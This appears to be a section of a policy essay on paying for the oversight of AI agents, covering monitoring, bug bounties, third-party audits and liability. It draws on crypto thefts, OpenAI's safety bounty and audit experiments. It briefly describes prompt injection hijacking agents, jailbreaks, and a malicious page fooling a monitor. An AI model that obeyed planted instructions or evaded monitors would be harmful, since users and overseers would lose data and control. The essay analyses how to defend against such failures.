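LayerZero had monitoring tools, but the altered servers sent them correct data and gave false data only to the verifier. The forgery was still visible in the public record. SQD's *The KelpDAO rsETH bridge exploit, reproduced from onchain data* (2026) compared the two blockchains and found that the real transfer with the forged message's serial number took place more than 12 hours later, for 0.001 rsETH. The forged amount was also 3.8 times the total users had ever sent along that route. An independent monitor could have spotted the mismatch immediately,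 but only after the money had left. Only a check before the release, such as a limit on transfer size, could have saved the first $292 million.

KelpDAO's keyholders paused its contracts about 46 minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) reports that the pause blocked an attempt to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million. The monitoring firm Cyvers put the margin at three minutes, according to BeInCrypto's *BitGo, Polygon Among Industry Giants Pushing Rate Limits*. If the second attempt would otherwise have succeeded, the pause prevented about a quarter of a potential $387 million loss.

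The attacker had meanwhile deposited most of the stolen rsETH in the lending protocol Aave and borrowed about $200 million against it. To limit the damage, Aave froze its markets for a widely used form of ether on five blockchains, including three where the attacker hadn't used Aave. These markets had held about $6.7 billion before the attack, and most of the affected users had never used rsETH.

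The Security Council of Arbitrum, another blockchain, froze 30,766 ether (about $71 million) of the proceeds about 58 hours after the theft. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council did this by briefly changing a core contract. The change let the council move the money without the owner's signature, which is the kind of power that makes users distrust emergency controls. BlockSec notes that the council could in principle move anyone's funds on Arbitrum the same way.

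### What carries over to agents

A record reduces the loss from an incident only if someone watches it, has the authority to act, and can act before the harm is final. In the airline example, the $70,000 of tracing buys the developer roughly the kind of record that a public blockchain makes available to everyone. Most of the risk reduction would have to come from the $50,000 spent on holds and on staff who answer alerts.

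The airline has some advantages over a DeFi protocol. It can often restore a seat after a mistaken cancellation, so a late alert may still help. It can also hold one booking without stopping service for everyone else, so a false alarm does much less harm. In a small sample, Elem and Talmon found that narrow interventions, such as freezing one account, contained attacks at least as well as broad ones.

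An agent that sends irreversible payments is more like KelpDAO's bridge, and the check on each payment has to use information the attacker doesn't control. If a malicious web page shows the agent one thing and the monitor another, the monitor could approve the payment for the same reason LayerZero's tools raised no alarm.

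## Bug bounties

Monitoring helps only when an attack is under way or about to start. Developers offer bug bounties in the hope that an outsider will report the flaw before then. Landsman and colleagues linked bounty programs to fewer smart-contract hacks, although the timing of the programs could explain much of the difference.

### From scope to repair

The developer first publishes a scope, which lists the systems outsiders may test, the kinds of damage that count and the reward for each. Immunefi's *Immutable* (2025) gives the terms for Immutable, a blockchain gaming company that runs its bounty on Immunefi's platform. The company pays $1,000 for a medium-severity flaw in a smart contract, $5,000 to $20,000 for a high-severity one and $50,000 to $1 million for a critical one.

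Researchers then search at their own expense. Anyone who finds a flaw must write a working attack, called a proof of concept, and run it on a private copy of the blockchain, because Immutable forbids tests on the live one. Immunefi screens the report, and once reviewers reproduce the attack and agree on its severity, the developer pays the researcher and fixes the code.

A developer could try to avoid paying by claiming that it already knew about the flaw. To earn a badge from Immunefi, a developer must therefore commit to disclosing known flaws or logging them on the platform, and it owes the full reward for any it left out. A developer can also refuse to pay. CryptoSlate's *DeFi Bug Bounty Wall of Shame has millions in unpaid bounties* describes a project that Immunefi removed for failing to pay at least $500,000. Removal warns other researchers but doesn't make the project pay the one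 who reported the flaw.

### Ten percent of the funds at risk

Immunefi recommends a reward of 10% of the funds at risk for a critical flaw, up to a cap. At that rate, reporting a flaw that exposes $5 million earns $500,000. Immutable caps its reward at $1 million, so the percentage falls once more than $10 million is at risk. Reporting a flaw that exposed $200 million would earn only 0.5% of that amount.

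Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* (2023) raises the objection that a hacker could steal everything instead of accepting 10%. A thief who took the $5 million might have to launder it, return part of it in negotiations or go to prison. But a thief who expected to keep 40%, or $2 million, would still make four times as much as the bounty, so only conscience or fear of punishment would deter the theft. The bounty probably matters mostly to people who wouldn't steal anyway, because it makes looking for bugs worth their time.

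Bounty hunters need bigger targets than thieves do. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) estimated when scanning contracts with AI becomes profitable if one in 1,000 is vulnerable. Attackers made a profit once an exploit was worth $6,000, while defenders needed $60,000. A reward of 10% of the exploit's value would produce exactly this tenfold gap, and cheaper AI would lower both figures without changing the ratio.

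A minimum reward gives researchers a reason to report bugs in small contracts promptly. If a contract holds $100,000, the 10% rule pays $10,000, and a researcher may keep quiet until deposits grow. Immutable's $50,000 minimum removes that incentive until deposits pass $500,000. Above that, waiting can increase the reward again. If a researcher expects deposits to grow from $5 million to $10 million, waiting would double the reward to $1 million, which is a gain on average if the chance that someone else finds the bug first is below 50%.

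### What Immunefi's figures measure

Immunefi's platform paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, or roughly $16,000 each, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). Immunefi counted about $972 million in losses to hacks across the crypto industry in the same period, while the security firm CertiK counted $1.31 billion, according to The Defiant.

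The two totals can't show how much a dollar of bounties saves, because many of the losses came from stolen keys and compromised servers, which a bounty on contract code doesn't cover. For example, the $292 million theft from KelpDAO, whose contracts worked as written, equals 30% of Immunefi's loss total.

Immunefi also says it has helped prevent more than $25 billion in losses. That figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe a theft that didn't happen. If thieves would have stolen only a tenth of the money exposed by the flaws it counts, the losses prevented would be about $2.5 billion.

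In a report on 593 bounty programs, Immunefi compares a median reward of $20,000 for a critical flaw with an average hack of about $25 million. A few huge thefts pull that average upward. The median hack in 2024 and 2025 took $2.2 million, 110 times the median reward. Using these medians, if thieves would have exploited one critical flaw in 100, each $20,000 reward would save an expected $22,000, which is close to breaking even. If they would have exploited one in five, it would save an expected $440,000. The report doesn't establish which rate is closer to the truth.

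It found that 93.9% of programs at least five years old had paid for at least one critical flaw. Many of these protocols had presumably been audited, so bounty researchers seem to find critical flaws that audits missed or that later changes introduced.

### Audit competitions

Immunefi also sells audit competitions, in which hundreds of researchers examine a developer's code for one to four weeks before launch and share a pool of prize money. Immunefi's *Audit Competitions* compares 58 such competitions with 1,178 published reports from Trail of Bits, Zellic and OpenZeppelin, three leading audit firms.

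| | Immunefi competitions | Private audits |
|---|---|---|
| Average critical and high-severity findings | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Median | 2 | 0 |
| Cost per such finding | $6,548 | about $66,000 |

Immunefi assumed a price of $100,000 for every audit and left its own fee out of the cost of a competition. The competitions and audits also covered different code, which is a bigger problem. An audit of a small update to a mature protocol should find less than a competition over a large new protocol. Researchers in a competition also earn more if the judges grade their findings as severe.

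Zellic, which sells audits and so has the opposite interest, warns that some platforms inflate their results by counting duplicate findings. Immunefi says it counted only unique ones. One case is a fairer test because auditors and contestants reviewed the same code. Auditors had examined the Flare network's FAssets software repeatedly since 2022, and a review of one part found no high-severity flaws a month before the contest. The 151 contestants then found nine. But Immunefi chose the example, and neither this case nor the wider comparison measures whether competitions reduced thefts.

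### Why higher rewards may not stop hacks

After thefts from Balancer and Yearn in late 2025, some commentators argued that larger bounties would have protected them. samczsun, who founded the group Security Alliance, disagreed in *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*. The essay treats bounties as one of three basic steps in securing a protocol, along with testing and audits, so the dispute is about where to spend additional money.

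The essay's first point is that the funds at risk grow with users' deposits, while the security budget comes out of the developer's own treasury. Protocols often let a thief keep about 10% in exchange for returning the rest, but it is harder for a developer to offer the same 10% in advance as a bounty. After a $200 million theft, the $20 million comes out of deposits that users would otherwise lose entirely. Before a theft, the developer would have to find the $20 million itself, because it has no legal authority to spend deposits and users are unlikely to grant it.

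Larger rewards may also fail to attract the right people. According to samczsun, few researchers can find flaws in complex protocols, and they avoid code that many others have already searched because they see little chance of finding anything. If rewards grow with deposits, those who find a flaw have a reason to delay reporting it. The developer must also keep the reward money available for a single flaw that may never turn up. The essay recommends spending the money on an audit every year instead, since each audit guarantees expert attention and can turn up any number of flaws.

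Researchers have kept finding critical flaws in older programs on Immunefi, and 129 programs received reports of them in at least two different calendar years. This is good evidence for having a bounty, but it doesn't show that doubling the reward would bring in more reports. Caps and minimum rewards reduce what a researcher can gain by waiting to report a flaw. Competition from AI tools does too, because the researcher can no longer assume that nobody else will find the flaw soon.

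The case for repeated audits also has gaps. A $500,000 reward fund would buy five audits at $100,000 each, but the developer pays for audits whether or not they find anything and keeps any reward that goes unclaimed. The median audit in Immunefi's comparison found nothing serious. samczsun expects auditors to try hard because a hack would damage their reputation, but Landsman and colleagues found that leading auditors lost little business, and only briefly, after a client was hacked. Still, reviewing Euler's donation function again in the eight months before the theft might have saved about $200 million. Annual audits seem most valuable for protocols that have changed since their last audit.

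Neither remedy gets around the budget problem. A developer that bears little of its users' losses has little reason to pay for either.

### OpenAI's bounty for unsafe behavior

AI companies have long paid researchers to report ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes other customers' accounts. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate public program for safety and abuse risks that may not count as security flaws. It covers prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action. It also covers agents that do something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful agent actions if the researcher can show that the harm is plausible and material.

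To qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty, a hijacking attack must work at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, though OpenAI runs private bounties for some of them. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program's top reward is $7,500, for a severe problem that the researcher can reproduce consistently and knows how to mitigate, and OpenAI decides whether and how much to pay. The company offers far more for security flaws, with base rewards of up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. In November it raised its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws and added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI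 raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 in its private program on biological risks for a single jailbreak that defeats its whole set of test questions.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Google's top reward for AI flaws at $20,000, with harmful actions by agents and leaks of sensitive data among the priorities. It puts Anthropic's at $35,000, for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. It found that OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six reports, with recent payments averaging $250, the minimum. The essay favors the explanation that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but low awareness of the program or strict judging would produce the same number. OpenAI doesn't publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting reports.

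### Why agents are a harder target

An agent may fall for a planted instruction on one visit to a web page and ignore it on the next, whereas a smart-contract attack that works once will work again under the same conditions. An attack that works on agents 10% of the time falls below OpenAI's threshold for hijacking attacks, but it would still hijack about 100 of 1,000 agents that visit the page. The Forum essay objects to the threshold for this reason. It also quotes program rules that allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can prove that the result wasn't a fluke.

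That proof can take a lot of testing. Suppose the airline's agent mishandles one shared booking in 200. A researcher would need about 600 test bookings to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and the developer might need as many again to confirm it. Some threshold is reasonable, because otherwise people could demand payment for every odd response. A better threshold would probably account for how many people use the agent and how much harm each failure does.

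Researchers can copy a smart contract and inspect every step of an attack, but with the airline's agent they see only its reply and the missing seat. The developer holds the trace, so they can't tell whether the model misread the request or the scaffolding dropped a passenger from the list. OpenAI still requires researchers to recommend a fix to earn its top reward. Testing on the live service could also cancel a stranger's flight, so the airline would have to provide a realistic test copy.

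Some failures have no single fix. If a model is too willing to guess what customers mean, more training may reduce the guessing but make the model worse at something else, whereas a programmer can repair Euler's donation function by adding the missing collateral check. OpenAI excludes disallowed content from its bug bounty partly because such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", as quoted in the Forum essay. The airline could still prevent the harm without fixing the model by adding a hold on shared bookings.

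Bounties for agents are also harder to price, because an agent has no public balance to take 10% of. In the running example, the agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. A report that let the developer remove this risk would save society an average of $500,000 a year, but a developer that bears 20% of the loss would save only $100,000. A developer interested only in profit would pay at most $100,000 for a year's protection, however much the report helped passengers.

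### Reports written by machines

Developers have to spend time on every report, even a wrong one. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, started a bounty in 2019 that paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. At first more than 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in plausible nonsense generated by AI. The team ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, and reports then came in substantially more slowly.

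But from about March, detailed and mostly machine-assisted reports began to arrive, even though curl no longer paid for them. *The pressure*, a post by curl's founder on daniel.haxx.se, describes more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and of much higher quality. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities, and the founder was spending almost all day on them. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), on the same blog, the team announced it would handle no vulnerability reports in July. Afterward, a third post, *What the bliss taught us* (2026), called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

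Curl therefore had two problems. Bounties attracted bad reports, so ending the payments helped, although other open-source projects that paid bounties saw no comparable surge. The good reports came without payment and overwhelmed the team because someone still had to verify and repair each flaw. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on smart contracts, found a similar gap between identifying flaws and repairing them. The best system identified the type of flaw in 56.4% of cases but produced a working repair in only 23.4%, and the cheapest search cost five cents a case.

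Companies with more staff are coping better. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lee (2026), a HackerOne executive, says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the proportion of useful reports is rising now that the company verifies researchers' identities and uses AI agents to process nearly half of all submissions. The company admits, however, that volume is still climbing. Immunefi charges researchers for each report in its competitions, an idea curl's founder had rejected because international payments are a burden and a fee might deter people with real findings.

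Machine-written reports can also be excellent. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, XBOW's AI tool reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking with 285 reported vulnerabilities because ordinary software tests, rather than a language model, confirmed each finding. Such a test could confirm that the airline's agent canceled a seat, but it couldn't easily confirm the error, which is that the customer hadn't asked for the cancellation.

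### Whether a bounty pays for observability

A developer can run a bug bounty without recording what its agents do. The developer pays for failures that outsiders notice and demonstrate, and can decline to pay for the rest.

Bounties make traces somewhat more useful. If a researcher supplies the time of a failed session, a developer with full traces can look up the run instead of trying hundreds of times to recreate it. If the airline's developer receives 100 reports a year and traces save five hours on each, at $100 an hour, the developer saves $50,000. That covers most of the $70,000 cost of tracing, so it could persuade a developer that also uses traces for debugging to pay for them. None of the saving goes toward the holds or the staff who answer alerts.

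Immutable's terms contain a more direct incentive. If an attacker could repeat a theft but the company can pause or upgrade the contract, the reward depends only on the first attack. For example, suppose a flaw lets a thief take $1 million at a time from a contract holding $10 million. The company owes $100,000 if it can pause or upgrade the contract and $1 million if it can't. This $900,000 reduction applies whether or not anyone is watching for the first theft.

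An agent developer could apply the same idea to monitoring by paying a bonus, on top of the reward for finding a flaw in the agent, whenever a researcher causes a harmful action in a test environment and no alert goes off. This would work best for clearly defined actions, such as canceling someone else's seat. But the developer decides what the bounty covers, and a developer with no monitoring has little reason to offer a reward for proving it.

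Outsiders would also miss failures that never reach them. When a clerk catches an agent's mistaken cancellation, the passenger keeps the seat and has nothing to report. The only evidence is in records that a bounty researcher can't open.

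## Independent audits of agents

If a developer grants access, an auditor can read records that a bounty researcher can't. In the airline case, the auditor could read the trace of the mistaken cancellation that the clerk caught, check whether anyone fixed the fault, and report the answer to people who can't see the trace. An airline could then learn something about the agent before buying it, while the developer keeps its data private.

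### What the label has to earn

The safety package costs the developer $120,000 a year and saves it $40,000. If passing an audit lets the developer sell its agent as certified, the certification has to bring in at least $80,000 a year plus the auditor's fee for the developer to break even.

The airline, which bears half of the loss, would save $100,000 a year from the package. It would pay at most that much for a label it trusted completely, so with one customer the audit can't cost more than $20,000. If the airline instead thinks that 90% of certified agents and 20% of uncertified ones have a working package, it will pay only $70,000 more for a certified agent, and the developer won't bother.

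The label also has to be hard to get without the package. A developer that skips the package but gets past the auditor collects the same premium and saves $80,000. At a premium of $100,000, buying the package is the better choice only if auditors catch more than 80% of the developers that don't have it. The fee doesn't affect this comparison because both kinds of developer pay it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect audits to ease the lemons problem by giving developers that pass an advantage in procurement, particularly with governments and regulated industries. Insurers could add to that advantage by using audit reports to speed up underwriting, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Smart contract audits are a discouraging precedent, since investors rewarded projects for being audited regardless of how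 many issues the audit had found. An airline's procurement staff may read audit reports more carefully than cryptocurrency investors do, but the reports would have to be informative for that to matter.

### What an agent audit examines

In 2025, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The reliability controls include tests for unauthorized tool calls, which come closest to the airline's error.

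Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says certification usually takes four to eight weeks. After the developer chooses which agents to submit, AIUC's staff compare its policies and safeguards with the standard and help it fill the gaps. AIUC then tests the agent with prompts meant to provoke invented answers, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an accredited audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, one of these firms, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. Sigman works for Schellman, another accredited firm, so both accounts come from companies that sell the audit.

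Thousands of hostile prompts could still miss the airline's error, because it arose from a customer's ordinary request to cancel "my Friday flight." An auditor would need to look at ordinary runs. A bounty researcher would have to stage about 600 tests, but an auditor with full traces could pull that many past runs on shared bookings. Someone would then have to compare each customer's request with what the agent did, which would take 50 hours at five minutes a run.

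Without traces, the auditor can test the agent and read a policy that staff answer alerts, but can't find out whether the hold on shared bookings ever stopped a cancellation or how long customers waited for a person to respond.

AIUC-1 requires less than such an audit would need. Its logging control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, is mandatory and applies every 12 months. The control's core parts call for recording details of system activity, such as inputs, processing steps and outputs, and storing them with "appropriate retention periods" and access controls. Protection against tampering is only supplemental. The typical evidence is a screenshot, for example of the logging code, sample log entries or the storage settings.

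A screenshot can show that logging was switched on, but not that the developer has a record of every run or that anyone could reconstruct a canceled booking from that record. The control also sets no minimum retention period, so a developer that deletes traces after a few weeks to limit its legal exposure might still pass. Nearly all the organizations with working agents in LangChain's survey already had some observability, so a rule that requires only logs would change little for most of them. Requiring complete, tamper-evident logs would probably change much more.

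The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a working draft hosted by the internet's main standards body, proposes linking the records of separate systems into one trail that outsiders can verify. An auditor could then check the software firm's trace against the reservation company's log of the cancellation.

### How soon an audit goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". An agent's behavior can change even when its model doesn't, because it also depends on the agent's standing instructions, filters, tools, memory and data sources, and on the rules that send requests to one model or another. Brundage and colleagues call changes in these settings configuration drift. For example, if the airline tells its agent to settle every request in a single reply, the agent may stop asking which passenger the customer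 means, even though its model hasn't changed since the audit.

Most of the regulated enterprises in Cleanlab's survey changed their agents' components at least every three months. If an eight-week audit begins just after one change and the next change comes 13 weeks after the first, the certificate matches the agent in use for five weeks. For the other 47 weeks of the year, the company has a certificate for an earlier version.

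AIUC reduces this problem by retesting certified agents every quarter. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, as Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results and find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would use software to monitor fast-changing settings and return after a major release or a serious incident. Traces would then become more valuable if they recorded the agent version and settings used in each run. However, a developer that could lose its label by changing an instruction might delay a change that fixes a fault. It would be sensible to allow small repairs after an automated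 retest and reserve the full review for larger changes, such as giving the agent a tool that can issue refunds.

### Audits of the largest developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits of companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would examine the whole company, because it may control its best-known product well while running a riskier system internally. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

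| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, and some internal information | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026 |
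| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough knowledge of systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to check that customers get the model the auditors examined. Auditors at these two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud, which is a serious weakness if a label is valuable enough that companies would cheat to get it. Many contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would gain from more auditing.

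The proposal leaves out companies that only build on other firms' models, which would probably include the airline's software firm. Brundage and colleagues argue that a safer model improves every product built on it, and that nobody can fully trust an audit of a product whose underlying model hasn't been audited. But they also warn that safe components can form an unsafe system. The airline's model may pass every test on its own, and the reservation system correctly carried out a valid cancellation, but only an audit of the agent would examine the two together.

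Illinois has adopted a narrower version of the idea. In July 2026 it became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

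Most agent developers train no such model, so the audit requirement doesn't apply to them. Even where it applies, the audit deals with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The $5 million loss in the running example is 0.5% of that property damage threshold.

The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The law lists the subjects a framework must address but lets the developer choose its own risk thresholds, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to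 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under SB 315, the developer picks and pays the auditor. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the audit provisions don't stop a developer that dislikes its report from hiring a different auditor the next year.

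Suppose an auditor charges $20,000 a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. A critical report puts $100,000 of future fees at risk. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being discovered, an auditor who cared only about money would write one unless discovery would cost them more than $2 million.

Developers choose their auditors under AIUC-1 too. Because the standard doesn't define "AI agent", they also decide which agent to certify and which of its tools and data flows to include. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps developers prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, not an adviser, but AIUC tests agents it has helped prepare. Zeltser compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid agencies for their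 credit ratings and this contributed to inflated ratings.

AIUC's founders reply that a careless certificate would cost them money, because their insurance business would have to pay for the losses. That gives AIUC a stronger reason to be careful than an auditor who disclaims all liability would have. But this incentive covers only agents that AIUC also insures, and only losses that lead to claims. If the passengers and other outsiders who bear 30% of the loss never learn that an agent caused it, AIUC loses nothing by overlooking their share.

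### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in India tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 factories a year. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

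*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the readings.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors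 received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories audited under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old rules, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

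Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence than any of the studies of smart-contract audits, and the experiment measured the harm itself as well as the reports. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting business despite the visits.

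The old system in Gujarat also shows that licensing and rotation achieve little when nobody checks the auditors' work. The 29% is a share of all audits, including those of clean factories, so auditors missed at least that share of the violations. In the running example, a $100,000 label would fail if auditors missed more than 20% of the developers without the package.

An audit of an agent is hard to recheck because the agent may not repeat its mistakes. For a recheck to be fair, the second auditor needs the same stored traces and the same version of the agent, which is one reason audit standards should require good records.

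Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can go without the certificate. Random assignment therefore needs either a legal requirement or large buyers who refuse uncertified agents. Rechecks are easier to add. If repeating a $20,000 audit costs another $20,000, rechecking one in five adds an average of $4,000 per audit. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

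### The Delve allegations

Software companies already buy something similar to an agent audit. In a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm assesses the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data, and business customers often ask for this report before they sign a contract. In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused the compliance startup Delve of faking evidence for such reports and using audit firms that approved them without proper checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

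The group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and said that 493 were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. It also alleged that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve denies the accusations, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

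Templates could explain the repeated wording, but not the conclusions that allegedly came before the evidence. Anonymous accusations are much weaker evidence than the repeated measurements in Gujarat. Still, the group's account is consistent with a market where customers want the label quickly and few people read the report. Buyers have some reason to read it, because IANS Research warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may face liability themselves.

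SOC 2 auditors have some outside supervision because accounting firms review one another's work. Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review. Lema also reports that the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has promised to act against any members found to have broken its standards in a case involving a compliance vendor. The AICPA has issued guidance on SOC 2 risks to its reviewers as the number of reports grows, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. AIUC-1 auditors have less outside supervision because AIUC accredits them itself.

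### Cost, checklists and confidentiality

A developer whose only customer is one airline can afford to spend at most $20,000 on an audit, and more thorough audits cost more than that. Large developers can spread the fee over many customers, but small ones can't, so the cost may keep careful small firms out of the certified market. Brundage and colleagues add that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones pay for audits while the public is still exposed to the least responsible companies.

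Paperwork can also displace safety work. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the judgment-based controls in AIUC-1's safety and society sections. An auditor could better test the airline's agent by trying to cancel another passenger's seat in a realistic test environment, checking whether the hold stops the cancellation, and timing how long a person takes to answer the alert. The developer could pass that test only if it had bought the $50,000 of holds and alert staff, which neither debugging savings nor bug bounties gave it much reason to buy.

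Developers also worry about letting outsiders see customers' data and trade secrets. SB 315 lets them restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on their premises. Developers must publish the audit report within 30 days but can remove sensitive details if they explain what kind of information they removed and why. These limits are reasonable, but each makes it harder for a buyer to judge how thorough the audit was.

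Like a trace, an audit report can become evidence against the developer. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, but that alone wouldn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy. The developer must keep that copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes legal protection as an incentive for certification. Frontier developers that opted in to oversight by competing private bodies, authorized and supervised by the government, would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection wouldn't cover the airline's error, which was the agent's own mistake. Even broader protection might not justify the cost of the safety package. With the package in place, the developer in the running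 example still expects to pay $60,000 a year for its share of losses (6% × 20% × $5 million). If certification eliminated that expense, the developer would gain a total of $100,000 a year from a package that costs $120,000, not counting the auditor's fee.

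## Liability rules and duties to keep records

A developer can decline an audit but not a lawsuit or an inspection. Courts can make it pay after its agent causes harm, and legislators can require it to keep records beforehand. Liability and record-keeping duties affect the developer's incentives in different ways.

| Rule | When the developer pays | Effect on the investment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | After harm, if it failed to take reasonable care | Lowers its share of the loss to about zero if it was careful |
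| Strict liability | After harm, however careful it was | Raises its share whether or not it buys the package |
| Presumption against missing records | After harm, unless it can disprove the claim | Raises its share only if it kept no records |
| Duty to keep records | When an inspector finds that records are missing | Adds an expected fine to the cost of not logging |

Negligence depends on what counts as reasonable care. Under a formula from the US judge Learned Hand, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The safety package costs $120,000 a year and prevents $200,000 in losses, so a court that knew these figures would find a developer negligent for not having it.

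A developer that buys the package then owes nothing for the incidents that still happen. If it would otherwise bear 20% of the loss, it saves the $100,000 it expected to pay (10% × 20% × $5 million). This saving is still less than the package's price, but the threshold for s drops from 60% to 24%. However, a court has to find out how careful the developer was. It can easily learn whether the agent had a hold on shared bookings, but only records show whether staff answered the alerts.

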